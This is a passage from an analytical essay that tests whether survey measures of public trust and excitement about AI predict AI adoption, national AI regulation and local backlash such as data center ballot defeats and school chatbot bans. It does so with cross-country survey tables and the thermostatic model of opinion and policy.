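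These are upper limits, because people could give several reasons, and removing one might leave the others in place. Someone who has never needed a chatbot may also say they distrust it because this sounds better than saying they haven't thought about it. Even so, the contrast suggests that distrust is a much bigger obstacle in the United States than in China. A forecasting model that gives trust the same effect in every country would not capture this difference.

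### Predicting growth

Trust may still predict how fast AI use will grow, even if income determines its level. The fair test is to forecast growth without survey data and see whether attitudes explain the errors. The forecast in the table assumes that every country's share of AI users grew by about 8% between the first and second halves of 2025, as the world's did (from 15.1% to 16.3%). People in the seven countries differed widely in how excited they were about AI in the spring 2025 Ipsos survey.

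| Country | Excited, 2025 | AI user share, early 2025 | Forecast for late 2025 | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 11.7% | 12.6% | 12.7% | +0.1 |
| South Korea | 69% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% | +2.7 |
| Singapore | 67% | 58.6% | 63.3% | 60.9% | −2.4 |
| India | 65% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 15.7% | +0.4 |
| Japan | 46% | 16.7% | 18.0% | 19.1% | +1.1 |
| United States | 38% | 26.3% | 28.4% | 28.3% | −0.1 |
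| Britain | 37% | 36.4% | 39.3% | 38.9% | −0.4 |

The forecast has the advantage of using the world growth rate, which nobody knew in advance, but it applies the same rate to every country. It misses by only about 1 point on average, so a survey could improve it only a little. Excitement doesn't explain the misses either. Use was an average of 0.2 points higher than forecast both in the four countries where most people were excited and in the other three. The two largest errors were in opposite directions, in South Korea and Singapore, even though people in the two countries were almost equally excited.

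This test covers only seven countries over half a year, and attitudes may take longer to affect use. Someone with the complete Ipsos and Microsoft data could repeat it over several years for every country that appears in both. That would be more informative than another correlation between attitudes and use in the same year.

South Korea and Japan exceeded the forecast by the most. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, user share grew by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 19% in the United States and 16% in Britain. Microsoft attributes this to the models becoming much better at Korean and Japanese, an explanation that doesn't involve attitudes. On the Korean university entrance exam, a model once used in the free version of ChatGPT scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o later scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100. On a general knowledge test, accuracy in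 Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English narrowed from 20 points to 9.

South Korea's growth in late 2025 fits the idea that GPT-5's better language skills raised use, as does the slower growth in English-speaking countries, where language was never a barrier. But South Korea's growth may have had other causes. A craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli brought in millions of new users in the spring of 2025, and the government was promoting AI in schools and public services. Better language skills also didn't produce a surge everywhere. The multilingual benchmark that Microsoft cites also covers Hindi and Indonesian, yet use in India and Indonesia grew by only about 11% and 9% in the second half of 2025, close to the world rate. Limited access to devices and office jobs may have held back use in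 those countries.

Trust could still have played some part in South Korea. A chatbot that stops making mistakes in Korean is more trustworthy, and people may notice this before they start to rely on it. South Koreans were also unusually excited about AI before the surge began. Japan's growth is harder to explain by trust. Only 21% of Japanese people in the Melbourne survey were willing to rely on AI in late 2024, one of the lowest shares of any country surveyed, yet Japan then had the third-fastest growth in Microsoft's data. Growth continued into the second quarter of 2026, when 24.7% of working-age people in Japan used AI, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The language benchmarks would have been a better guide to Japan's growth than trust, which suggested that Japan would lag.

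### Using AI without trusting it

In the 2026 AI Monitor, 63% of respondents agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. At face value, this means distrust rarely stops people from using them.

The statement is a poor measure, however, because it combines two claims. People who never use AI should disagree with it, but so should people who use AI every day and trust it completely. "Not always" is also a low bar, since even people who trust AI most of the time could agree. And if 63% of respondents really use AI, the Ipsos samples use it far more than their populations do, since Microsoft estimates use that high only in the Emirates and Singapore. The figure describes online respondents, some of whom will agree with almost any statement.

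Even if the survey figures are discounted heavily, many people clearly use AI while doubting it, which makes sense when mistakes do little harm. A woman who asks a chatbot for dinner recipes needs very little trust because she can judge the recipes herself, but she needs much more if she asks about the dose of a medicine and doesn't plan to check the answer. Trust may therefore affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it at all.

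Microsoft's measure can't detect such an effect because it counts a visit about a recipe the same as a visit about medicine. A survey question about how often people use AI can't detect it either. A better outcome to measure would be how much people let AI do without checking, such as acting on its medical advice or sending an email they haven't read. Companies that run chatbots could measure some of this from their records, for example by counting how often users edit a draft before sending it or let an agent make a purchase without reviewing it. If trust predicts any kind of use well, it probably predicts this kind. A country could have a high share of AI users but very few people who rely on AI in this way.

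## Whether attitudes predict regulation

Individuals decide whether to use a chatbot, but a government sets AI law for a whole country. Public opinion could therefore be a good predictor of which countries regulate AI, especially where politicians need votes, even if it is a poor predictor of who uses it. The Melbourne team's survey announcement, reprinted in The New Times as *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, describes the results as a "public mandate" for national and international rules.

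### Wanting rules, approving of present ones and trusting the government

That mandate is based on the 70% of people in the Melbourne survey who believed AI needs regulation. In the same survey, 43% thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The two shares add to 113%, so at least 13% must have given both answers. They may think that AI needs rules but that existing laws on privacy and product safety already provide them.

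The people with most reason to press for a new law are those who want regulation and don't consider the present rules adequate. Based on the two totals, their share could be anywhere from 27% to 57%. Gillespie and colleagues could show the exact share by publishing how many people gave each combination of answers.

Trust in the government to regulate AI could lead to more regulation or less. People who trust their government might support a new AI law because they expect it to work, or see no need for one because they expect officials to manage without it. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, this trust averaged 54% and ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

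Asking people whether they fear too much regulation or too little is more useful for forecasting. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states that Stanford HAI reproduces, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. About a third weren't sure. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to fear too little regulation (51%), and party affiliation made little difference.

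### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the share with some or a lot of trust.

| Public | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
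| Britain | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
| South Korea | 55% | 53% | 58% | 21% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Japan | 41% | 43% | 41% | 7% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Median of 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

These answers depend heavily on what people think of each power in general, and few respondents are likely to have compared the EU's AI rules with anyone else's. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who didn't.

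People's trust in their own country to regulate AI also depends on who governs it. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most countries. Under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democratic politicians were campaigning for stricter rules, so low trust among Democrats didn't mean that their party wanted to leave AI unregulated.

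Ipsos and Pew disagree on which publics trust their governments on AI. Both ran surveys in the first four months of 2025, and 21 countries appear in both. In Argentina, Ipsos found that 61% trusted the government on AI, while Pew found that 33% trusted the country. In Hungary, the figures were 33% in Ipsos and 56% in Pew. Across the 21 countries, the correlation between the two surveys is only about 0.3, and without India and Indonesia it is roughly zero. The surveys differ in their samples and their wording ("responsibly" in Ipsos, "effectively" in Pew). Whatever the cause, a measure that ranks countries so differently from one survey to the next is unlikely to predict their laws.

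### How political scientists test the link

Public opinion can influence policy in two ways. Voters can elect politicians who already share their views, or politicians in office can change course because they fear losing votes. The second works only if politicians know what the public wants, and they often misjudge it.

The best-known model of the relationship comes from the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. When pollsters ask whether the government should do more, they measure a gap:

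demand for more = policy people want − policy they have

Suppose people want AI rules at level 7 on an invented 0-to-10 scale of strictness, and the law is at level 3. Demand for stricter rules is the difference, 4. If parliament raises the law to level 6, demand falls to 1, even though people like AI no more than before. If a more powerful kind of AI then makes people want level 9, demand rises to 3 under the same law.

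The model predicts two effects, which researchers test separately:

change in policy = a + b × last year's demand + c × party in power

change in demand = change in what people want − change in policy

If b is positive, governments do more after the public has asked for more. The second equation tests whether the public notices what the government does. If it does, demand should drop after the government acts. Wlezien's *Dynamics of Representation* (1996) applied both ideas to American defense spending, and Wlezien and Soroka later applied the method to other countries.

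Spending suits this kind of test because governments publish it every year in a single unit. AI law is harder to use because a researcher would first have to score each law for strictness, and most countries have passed at most one general AI law, which leaves at most one change to explain. The 27 EU members share the same law, so they count as one case. The survey data are also limited, since the Melbourne team's two waves give only one change in opinion for each of 17 countries.

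Wlezien expected the thermostat to work where policy is clearly defined and matters to the public. Later research has generally found that opinion affects policy more on salient issues, those that people consider important relative to others. A senator can safely ignore a 70% majority if almost no one in it would change their vote over the issue. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, but the answers are hard to interpret because AI could drop off the list either when people care less about it or when a recession worries them more.

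People also have to hear what the government has done. Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports Wlezien and Stuart Soroka's finding that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, not only its best-informed members. An AI law with long transition periods and dense technical annexes may give reporters little to cover.

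Germany provides a rough check on the model. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, between the two Melbourne waves. If Germans had noticed it and wanted the same strictness as before, more of them should have called AI laws adequate in late 2024. Instead, that share fell, and the fall was the largest among the 17 countries. This doesn't refute the model, because none of the Act's duties applied yet and ChatGPT had probably raised the level of protection people wanted. But it does show that a new law can have little effect on public demand in its first months.

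For the same reason, only polls taken before a decision are fair evidence about its causes. Suppose people in two countries want regulation at level 7, but one country has a law at level 6 and the other at level 3. A poll taken now would find much more demand for action in the second country, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that demand for regulation prevents it.

### Laws and the opinions that came before them

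The table pairs each of the main decisions with an earlier survey result. No single survey covers all the decisions, so the results come from different questions, and only large differences between them are informative.

| Place | Opinion beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2017: 88% thought robots and AI needed careful management (Eurobarometer) | April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act |
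| China | Late 2022: willingness to rely on AI averaged 5.3 out of 7 (Melbourne) | July 2023: regulators issue binding rules for generative AI services |
| Britain | November 2023: 26% trusted AI (Edelman) | July 2024: the government promises a bill on the most powerful models |
| South Korea | Late 2022: 57% excited about AI (Melbourne) | December 2024: parliament passes a binding AI law |
| Japan | Late 2024: 70% at least moderately worried, 21% willing to rely on AI (Melbourne) | May 2025: parliament passes a law to promote AI, without fines |
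| EU | Early 2025: a median of 54% in nine member states trusted the EU to regulate AI (Pew) | November 2025: the Commission proposes to delay part of the AI Act |
| United States | June 2025: 50% more concerned than excited (Pew) | December 2025: the president orders action against state AI laws |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before most of the recurring surveys included questions about AI. The Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as hiring. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the requirements for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. In its "digital omnibus" of November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, and by a year for AI inside products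 such as machinery.

European opinion doesn't explain that change of direction. In Germany, the share of people at ease with current AI law had been falling, and about seven in ten Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI. The Commission's stated reasons were that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that Europe had to become more competitive. The share of Germans who see benefits in AI products did rise by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 in the Ipsos survey, which might support the opinion theory, but people can see more benefits in AI without wanting weaker rules.

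South Korea and Japan are the most useful pair to compare because they are rich, neighboring democracies that passed AI laws within five months of each other. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems and to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. It took effect in January 2026, with a grace period before any fines. Japan's law requires the government to draw up a national AI plan and lets officials investigate harmful uses, but it has no penalties. If worry produced strict laws, Japan would have the stricter one, since Japanese respondents to the Melbourne survey were only about half as likely as South Koreans to be excited about AI.

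China also fits the thermostat model poorly. Chinese respondents were among the most willing to rely on AI, and their government was among the first to impose binding rules on chatbots. Its *Interim Measures* of 2023 require companies to assess the security of their services and register their algorithms with the authorities if the services are open to the public and could influence opinion. The model assumes that politicians fear elections, so it was never meant for China. Officials there may still worry about public anger, but the government would want to control political content in chatbots' answers whatever the public thought of AI.

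British trust in AI was very low in July 2024, when the government announced in the King's Speech that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. It had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. Edelman found that trust had risen to 36% by October 2025, which might have slightly reduced the pressure on ministers to act. But trust was still low, and a larger share of people were mainly concerned about AI in Britain than in South Korea or Japan. British newspapers attributed the delay largely to ministers' wish to stay aligned with the US government.

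About half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in mid-2023, and about half still were in mid-2026, but US federal policy changed direction in between. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Steady public concern can't explain the timing of this shift, but the change of president in January 2025 does.

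### Why majorities for regulation explain so little

Public support for AI disclosure is nearly the same across the countries surveyed, so it can't explain why their disclosure laws differ. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of people wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, and Stanford HAI notes that people in all 30 countries shared this view. A forecaster who expected a disclosure law wherever a majority supported disclosure would have predicted one in all 30 countries and been wrong about many of them.

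The 70% in the Melbourne survey has the same weakness, and it groups together people who mean different things by "regulation". One person may be thinking of labels on AI pictures and another of a ban on training larger models. Respondents could also agree that AI needs regulation without weighing the possible downsides, because the statement doesn't mention slower progress, higher prices or jobs that might move abroad.

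Countries differ more when a survey question forces a trade-off. Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between scientific advances and regulation, in wording that favored the advances. 70% of South Koreans chose the advances, compared with 54% of Britons and 53% of Americans, even though South Korea already had a binding national law. This could be a thermostatic effect, in which demand for rules falls once parliament has acted, although the law had barely begun to apply. Either way, a forecaster with only these answers would have picked the wrong country as the one with a binding law.

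American states make a better comparison than countries because their residents live under the same federal government and took the same survey. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, names three state laws on the most advanced AI models, in Illinois, California and New York (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). If public opinion drove these laws, they should come from states where an unusually large share of people fear that AI will be regulated too little.

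| State | Regulation won't go far enough | Regulation will go too far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 48% | 20% | +28 |
| Washington | 48% | 24% | +24 |
| Illinois | 41% | 25% | +16 |
| All states | 41% | 27% | +14 |
| California | 39% | 28% | +11 |
| New York | 36% | 31% | +5 |

None of the three states stands out for its support of regulation. New Yorkers and Tennesseans were the most likely in the country to fear that regulation would go too far, yet New York passed a frontier AI law. The question was about federal rules, and New Yorkers who distrust the federal government might welcome a state law. The samples in single states are also small enough that a gap of a few points may be chance. Still, if opinion had a strong effect, states like Missouri should have been at least somewhat more likely to pass such laws. California, New York and Illinois all have a Democratic governor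 and legislature. Washington State does too, so party control made such laws easier to pass but did not guarantee them.

### What else could explain the differences

Industry influence is the most obvious alternative to public opinion as an explanation for regulation. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a strict federal law would mainly burden firms that employ American voters and fund American campaigns. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, after fierce opposition from much of the industry. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based on transparency. Public concern about AI was about as high both times, but the second bill required less of the companies.

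Industry interests also help explain the European case. Late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, and France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect. But South Korea and China also have large AI industries, and both legislated early. Domestic AI companies seem to affect what a law contains more reliably than whether one passes.

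Legal tradition explains much of the form that AI regulation takes. The AI Act copies the EU's method for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which manufacturers show that a product meets common standards before they sell it. Japan has long preferred guidance that companies follow voluntarily, and its AI law continues that approach. Britain has left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicine and finance. In the United States, states can legislate when Congress does not, which is why much of the American debate is about whether the federal government will let them. These traditions don't change from year to year, so they can't explain why the Commission wanted to slow down in 2025 or why Britain held back a bill it had promised.

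Geopolitics better explains the timing of regulation. According to Trahan, the Trump administration repeatedly argued that America would lose its lead in AI to China if it adopted guardrails. The Commission's case for delay reflects the same fear of falling behind. This fear can also push governments to legislate, as in South Korea, where the new law combines safety duties with state support for the industry.

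Seven decisions are far too few to estimate how much each of these factors matters, but they do allow a comparison of rough forecasts. Forecasts based only on each country's party in power, legal habits and position in the AI race would have been fairly accurate. Adding the survey figures would have made them worse for Japan and South Korea and changed little elsewhere.

### Evidence that opinion did matter

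Opinion may still affect how strongly politicians resist or promote a law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill the House had passed. The industry and the White House had wanted the ban, but hardly any senator wanted to be on record as protecting AI companies from state law. State governments lobbied hard against the ban, so the vote doesn't isolate the effect of public opinion.

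The link is more direct in Japan, where the government used public anxiety to justify an AI law. The Cabinet Office's one-page outline of the bill, presented in 2025, listed two problems that the law should address: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many members of the public were anxious about it. The law was nevertheless one of the mildest, and the outline treated anxiety partly as an obstacle to adoption. Public worry apparently helped to put AI on the agenda without determining how strict the rules would be.

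American lawmakers mostly cite domestic evidence. Trahan bases her case for new legislation on exit polls and local ballot measures on data centers from the November 2026 elections, not on any cross-national survey. She has an incentive to read the results as demand for the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in the summer of 2026. No ballot included her proposals, such as giving independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies and letting the government pause dangerous models.

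### The 2026 congressional elections

Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm calls AI a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on it, citing lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Politicians behaved as if voters cared about the issue. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

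It is much less clear whether AI won them votes. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't establish that AI decided their votes, because voters can call any number of issues major and the question combined AI with data centers. NBC also found that voters were most concerned with economic issues (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

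The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) show that people can oppose data centers without that opposition changing their vote. Most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "AI boosters", based on the magazine's earlier scoring of every member of Congress on AI policy. This count is hard to interpret without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters in the first place. If three-quarters were, then 15 losers picked at random would include at least 13 boosters about one time in four. Members who lose also tend to come from closely divided districts, whatever their views on AI.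 A proper test would compare boosters and skeptics of the same party in similar districts. Newsweek's Senate figure is unusable because it reports two out of five as 60%.

Campaign spending doesn't show that industry money overrode public opinion either. According to Gage, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million. Groups that favor lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want stricter rules or campaign against the industry spent $44.4 million. In September, Janssen (2026) had warned in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that the industry's influence on politics would not go away soon, but the main industry group lost the only competitive race it entered.

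Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI news site Transformer, argues that AI seems to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the exit polls better. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in Transformer's *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, later suggested a compromise, that AI was connected to issues that did move votes, such as the economy and corruption. That is plausible but would be hard to disprove.

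The Democrats' win in Congress can change AI law even if AI didn't decide the election. Hashim thinks strong federal legislation has become much more likely, and expects a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the result also upends Republican plans to override state AI laws. If voters chose Democrats mainly because of the cost of living, however, a new AI law would be a by-product of economic discontent, and surveys of trust in AI could not have predicted it.

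A law is far from certain. With 55 Senate seats, Democrats need five Republican votes to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster, and then they need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Irwin and colleagues also expect Democrats to divide over what to do, because the winners agree on little beyond the need to act.

The new Congress will provide a test of the thermostatic model. In 2025, 41% of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough. If Congress passes a strong, well-publicized law in 2027, that share should fall, even if Americans like AI no better than before. If it stays the same or rises, either people will not have noticed the law or their alarm about AI will have grown faster than Congress could reassure them.

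## Whether attitudes predict backlash

People can restrict AI without a national law, for example by voting down a data center, banning chatbots in a school district or going on strike. If surveys of attitudes predict this kind of resistance, it should be most common where people worry about AI most and trust it least. Several surveys had ranked Americans among the most nervous and least trusting publics, and in November 2026 US voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot on the subject. This seems to fit the prediction, but those voters may have been thinking about their water supply more than about AI.

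### How to count backlash

Backlash is organized or official resistance to AI or its infrastructure, such as protests, bans, lawsuits and ballot defeats. Someone who dislikes and avoids chatbots isn't part of the backlash unless they also take some action against them, such as signing a petition.

Backlash events have no common unit of measurement. In 2023 about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI, and a simple count would give their strike the same weight as one village's protest against a data center. Motives are also mixed, since the writers wanted better pay too, and people who protest against a data center may have no objection to AI.

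The best event data covers only disputes over American data centers. Data Center Watch tracks projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026), which draws on its work, reports that local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums (temporary bans) by June 2026. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute values stalled or blocked projects at more than $100 billion in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). But dollar totals give most weight to the largest announced projects, some of which might have failed anyway for lack of power or money. They also leave out strikes, school bans, authors' lawsuits and all events abroad. ACLED, a nonprofit that records protests, covers far more countries, but it has no separate category for AI and misses protests that no one is free to report.

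Comparisons of backlash between countries should also account for how much AI infrastructure each country has for people to oppose. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for about 45% of the electricity that data centers used worldwide in 2024, though it has only about 4% of the world's people. Even if Americans and Germans felt the same about data centers, Americans would have more of them to oppose.

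### The American ballots

CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

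Those towns are not a random sample of the country, because a citizens' measure reaches the ballot only where enough opponents have signed a petition for it. The results show that opponents can win where they are organized, but not how other towns would have voted.

Polls from earlier in the year would have given very different forecasts. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found large majorities against local data centers. But a Harvard poll described in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) found more support than opposition. So did Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, according to Axios (2026). A Public First poll for *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*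 (2026), published by the technology think tank ITIF, had a result in between. Because a ballot records only people who take a side, the last column leaves out respondents who didn't.

| Poll on a local data center, 2026 | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% | About 26% | About 73% |
| Harvard, published in April | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Milltown Partners, published in June | 34% | 38% | 47% |
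| Annenberg, June to July | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First and ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 64% |

The Gallup and Annenberg results were close to the actual 77%, while the Harvard and Milltown polls suggested the industry would win narrowly. The close match may be partly luck, because people in towns with a measure were probably more opposed than the average American.

General attitudes to AI would also have predicted the ballot results correctly. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI and 10% mainly excited, so 83% of those who leaned either way were concerned. The results therefore can't show whether voters were judging AI or the building.

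Neither kind of attitude predicted where the ballots would be held. Gallup found about as much opposition in the South (75%) as in the Midwest (76%), and less in the East and West. Yet five of the ten states with measures were in the Midwest and only one, Florida, was in the South. Local law probably explains much of this. According to Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, Texans and Michiganders support a statewide ban about equally, but only one Texas county has a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. Texas counties have very little power over land use, while local governments in Michigan can write zoning rules.

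### AI or local complaints?

To separate the two explanations, pollsters have to ask the same people about both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two such surveys, from February to March and June to July 2026, each of about 1,300 people from a probability-based panel. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between them. The share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about 68%. Because these opinions hardly changed, they do little to explain the 12-point rise in opposition.

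In the same surveys, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But heavy users were almost as likely as nonusers to oppose a local data center (60% and 64%). If distrust of AI were the main reason for opposition, heavy users should have been much less opposed. This test is imprecise, since chance alone could make a true gap of 11 points look like 4. Age may also hide part of the effect, because adults under 30 were the most opposed (70%) and are probably overrepresented among heavy users.

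Opponents mostly talk about local harm. When Gallup asked them to explain their view in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. The blogger Andy Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, a wide range because Gallup has two categories for AI and doesn't show how many people are in both.

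Campaigns used similar language. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers to "protect air quality, drinking water resources, and public health", according to Spotlight PA (2026). In Texas, where data centers get a large tax exemption, an organizer said that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

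Electricity bills may matter less than news coverage suggests. About two-thirds of people in the Harvard poll expected a data center to raise local power prices, but their expectations about their community's quality of life mattered about twice as much to their opinion as their expectations about prices. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that no other single factor mattered as much as expected quality of life.

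There is also good evidence that AI makes data centers less popular. In the ITIF poll, Americans supported building more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage by 42% to 24%, a net support of +18. Net support for data centers that train AI models was −2. The same poll found net support of +21 for a local warehouse and −20 for a local data center. If the 20-point drop for AI also applies to local projects, it accounts for about half of that 41-point gap. The true share could be smaller, since people may associate AI with larger buildings that use more water and power, as Masley points out.

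In a randomized experiment, the National Security Institute compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data center. However, data centers are also newer and less familiar to most people than landfills, which might explain the difference. A better experiment would describe two buildings of the same size, with the same demand for water and power, only one of which runs AI.

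Milltown Partners reached a similar conclusion from its survey of 6,872 registered voters. RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that much of the opposition to data centers reflected unease about AI, the influence of technology companies and who will share in the gains. Milltown's clients include AI labs, which have less reason to welcome this finding than a company that wants to argue that data centers do little local harm.

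Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Fortune that many opponents of data centers don't live near one and that "what they oppose is AI". Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that Pew also found that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views. But distance alone doesn't show that people oppose AI, because they can worry about data centers' water use without living near one.

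*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that physical harm can't be the main reason people dislike data centers, because they are now less popular than coal plants, which kill people. This argument would be convincing if people judged the harm accurately. Masley blames years of alarming coverage, including a widely repeated claim that data centers had raised household electricity bills by 267%. That figure was for wholesale prices at one point on the grid in New York.

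Most likely, complaints about resources and local life drove the rise in opposition during 2026, while distrust of AI made people readier to believe those complaints and less willing to put up with a data center that serves AI. If so, a national survey of trust in AI would help show which countries are receptive to a campaign against data centers, but not when the campaign will start.

### Limits on AI in schools

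School restrictions are a more direct form of resistance to AI because they target the chatbots themselves. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

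National attitudes don't predict the timing well here either. New York had already blocked ChatGPT in its schools in January 2023, and it lifted the block that May, although Americans' concern about AI was rising quickly in those months. The city later tightened its rules, after concern had been level for three years.

The subject of people's worry doesn't match the backlash well either. In the Annenberg survey, respondents rated AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Education and skills had a net rating of −11, one of the mildest results, whereas children's safety online had −50. Parents may see a classroom chatbot as more of a safety issue than a learning issue. School districts can also act quickly, because a few officials can change the rules for hundreds of thousands of children without needing a legislative majority.

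### Resistance in other countries

Public First asked people in 15 countries about building more data centers. Support was lowest in the United States, at 26%, compared with roughly a third in Britain, France and Germany, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to TechInformed. The order roughly matches general opinion of AI in the same survey, in which Americans and Canadians were the most negative about what AI will do to society and Nigerians the most positive (GZERO Media, 2026).

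Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". This exaggerates the difference in opinion, because Western Europeans were only about 7 points more supportive than Americans. European officials also resisted data centers long before the current boom. In 2019, Amsterdam stopped approving new ones for about a year, and Ireland's grid operator later stopped most new connections around Dublin. Surveys about AI could not have predicted those decisions, because they came from shortages of land and power.

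Australia shows that a nervous public doesn't always produce much backlash. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. Yet Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), which draws on several surveys and focus groups, describes Australians as "broadly cautious rather than hostile". Residents have objected to particular data centers, and writers and musicians successfully lobbied against letting AI companies train on their work for free. But there has been nothing like the American ballots. Australians can't force a public vote by collecting signatures, and state governments can take decisions on large projects away from local councils. Resistance may also be less visible because Australia has no equivalent of Data Center Watch.

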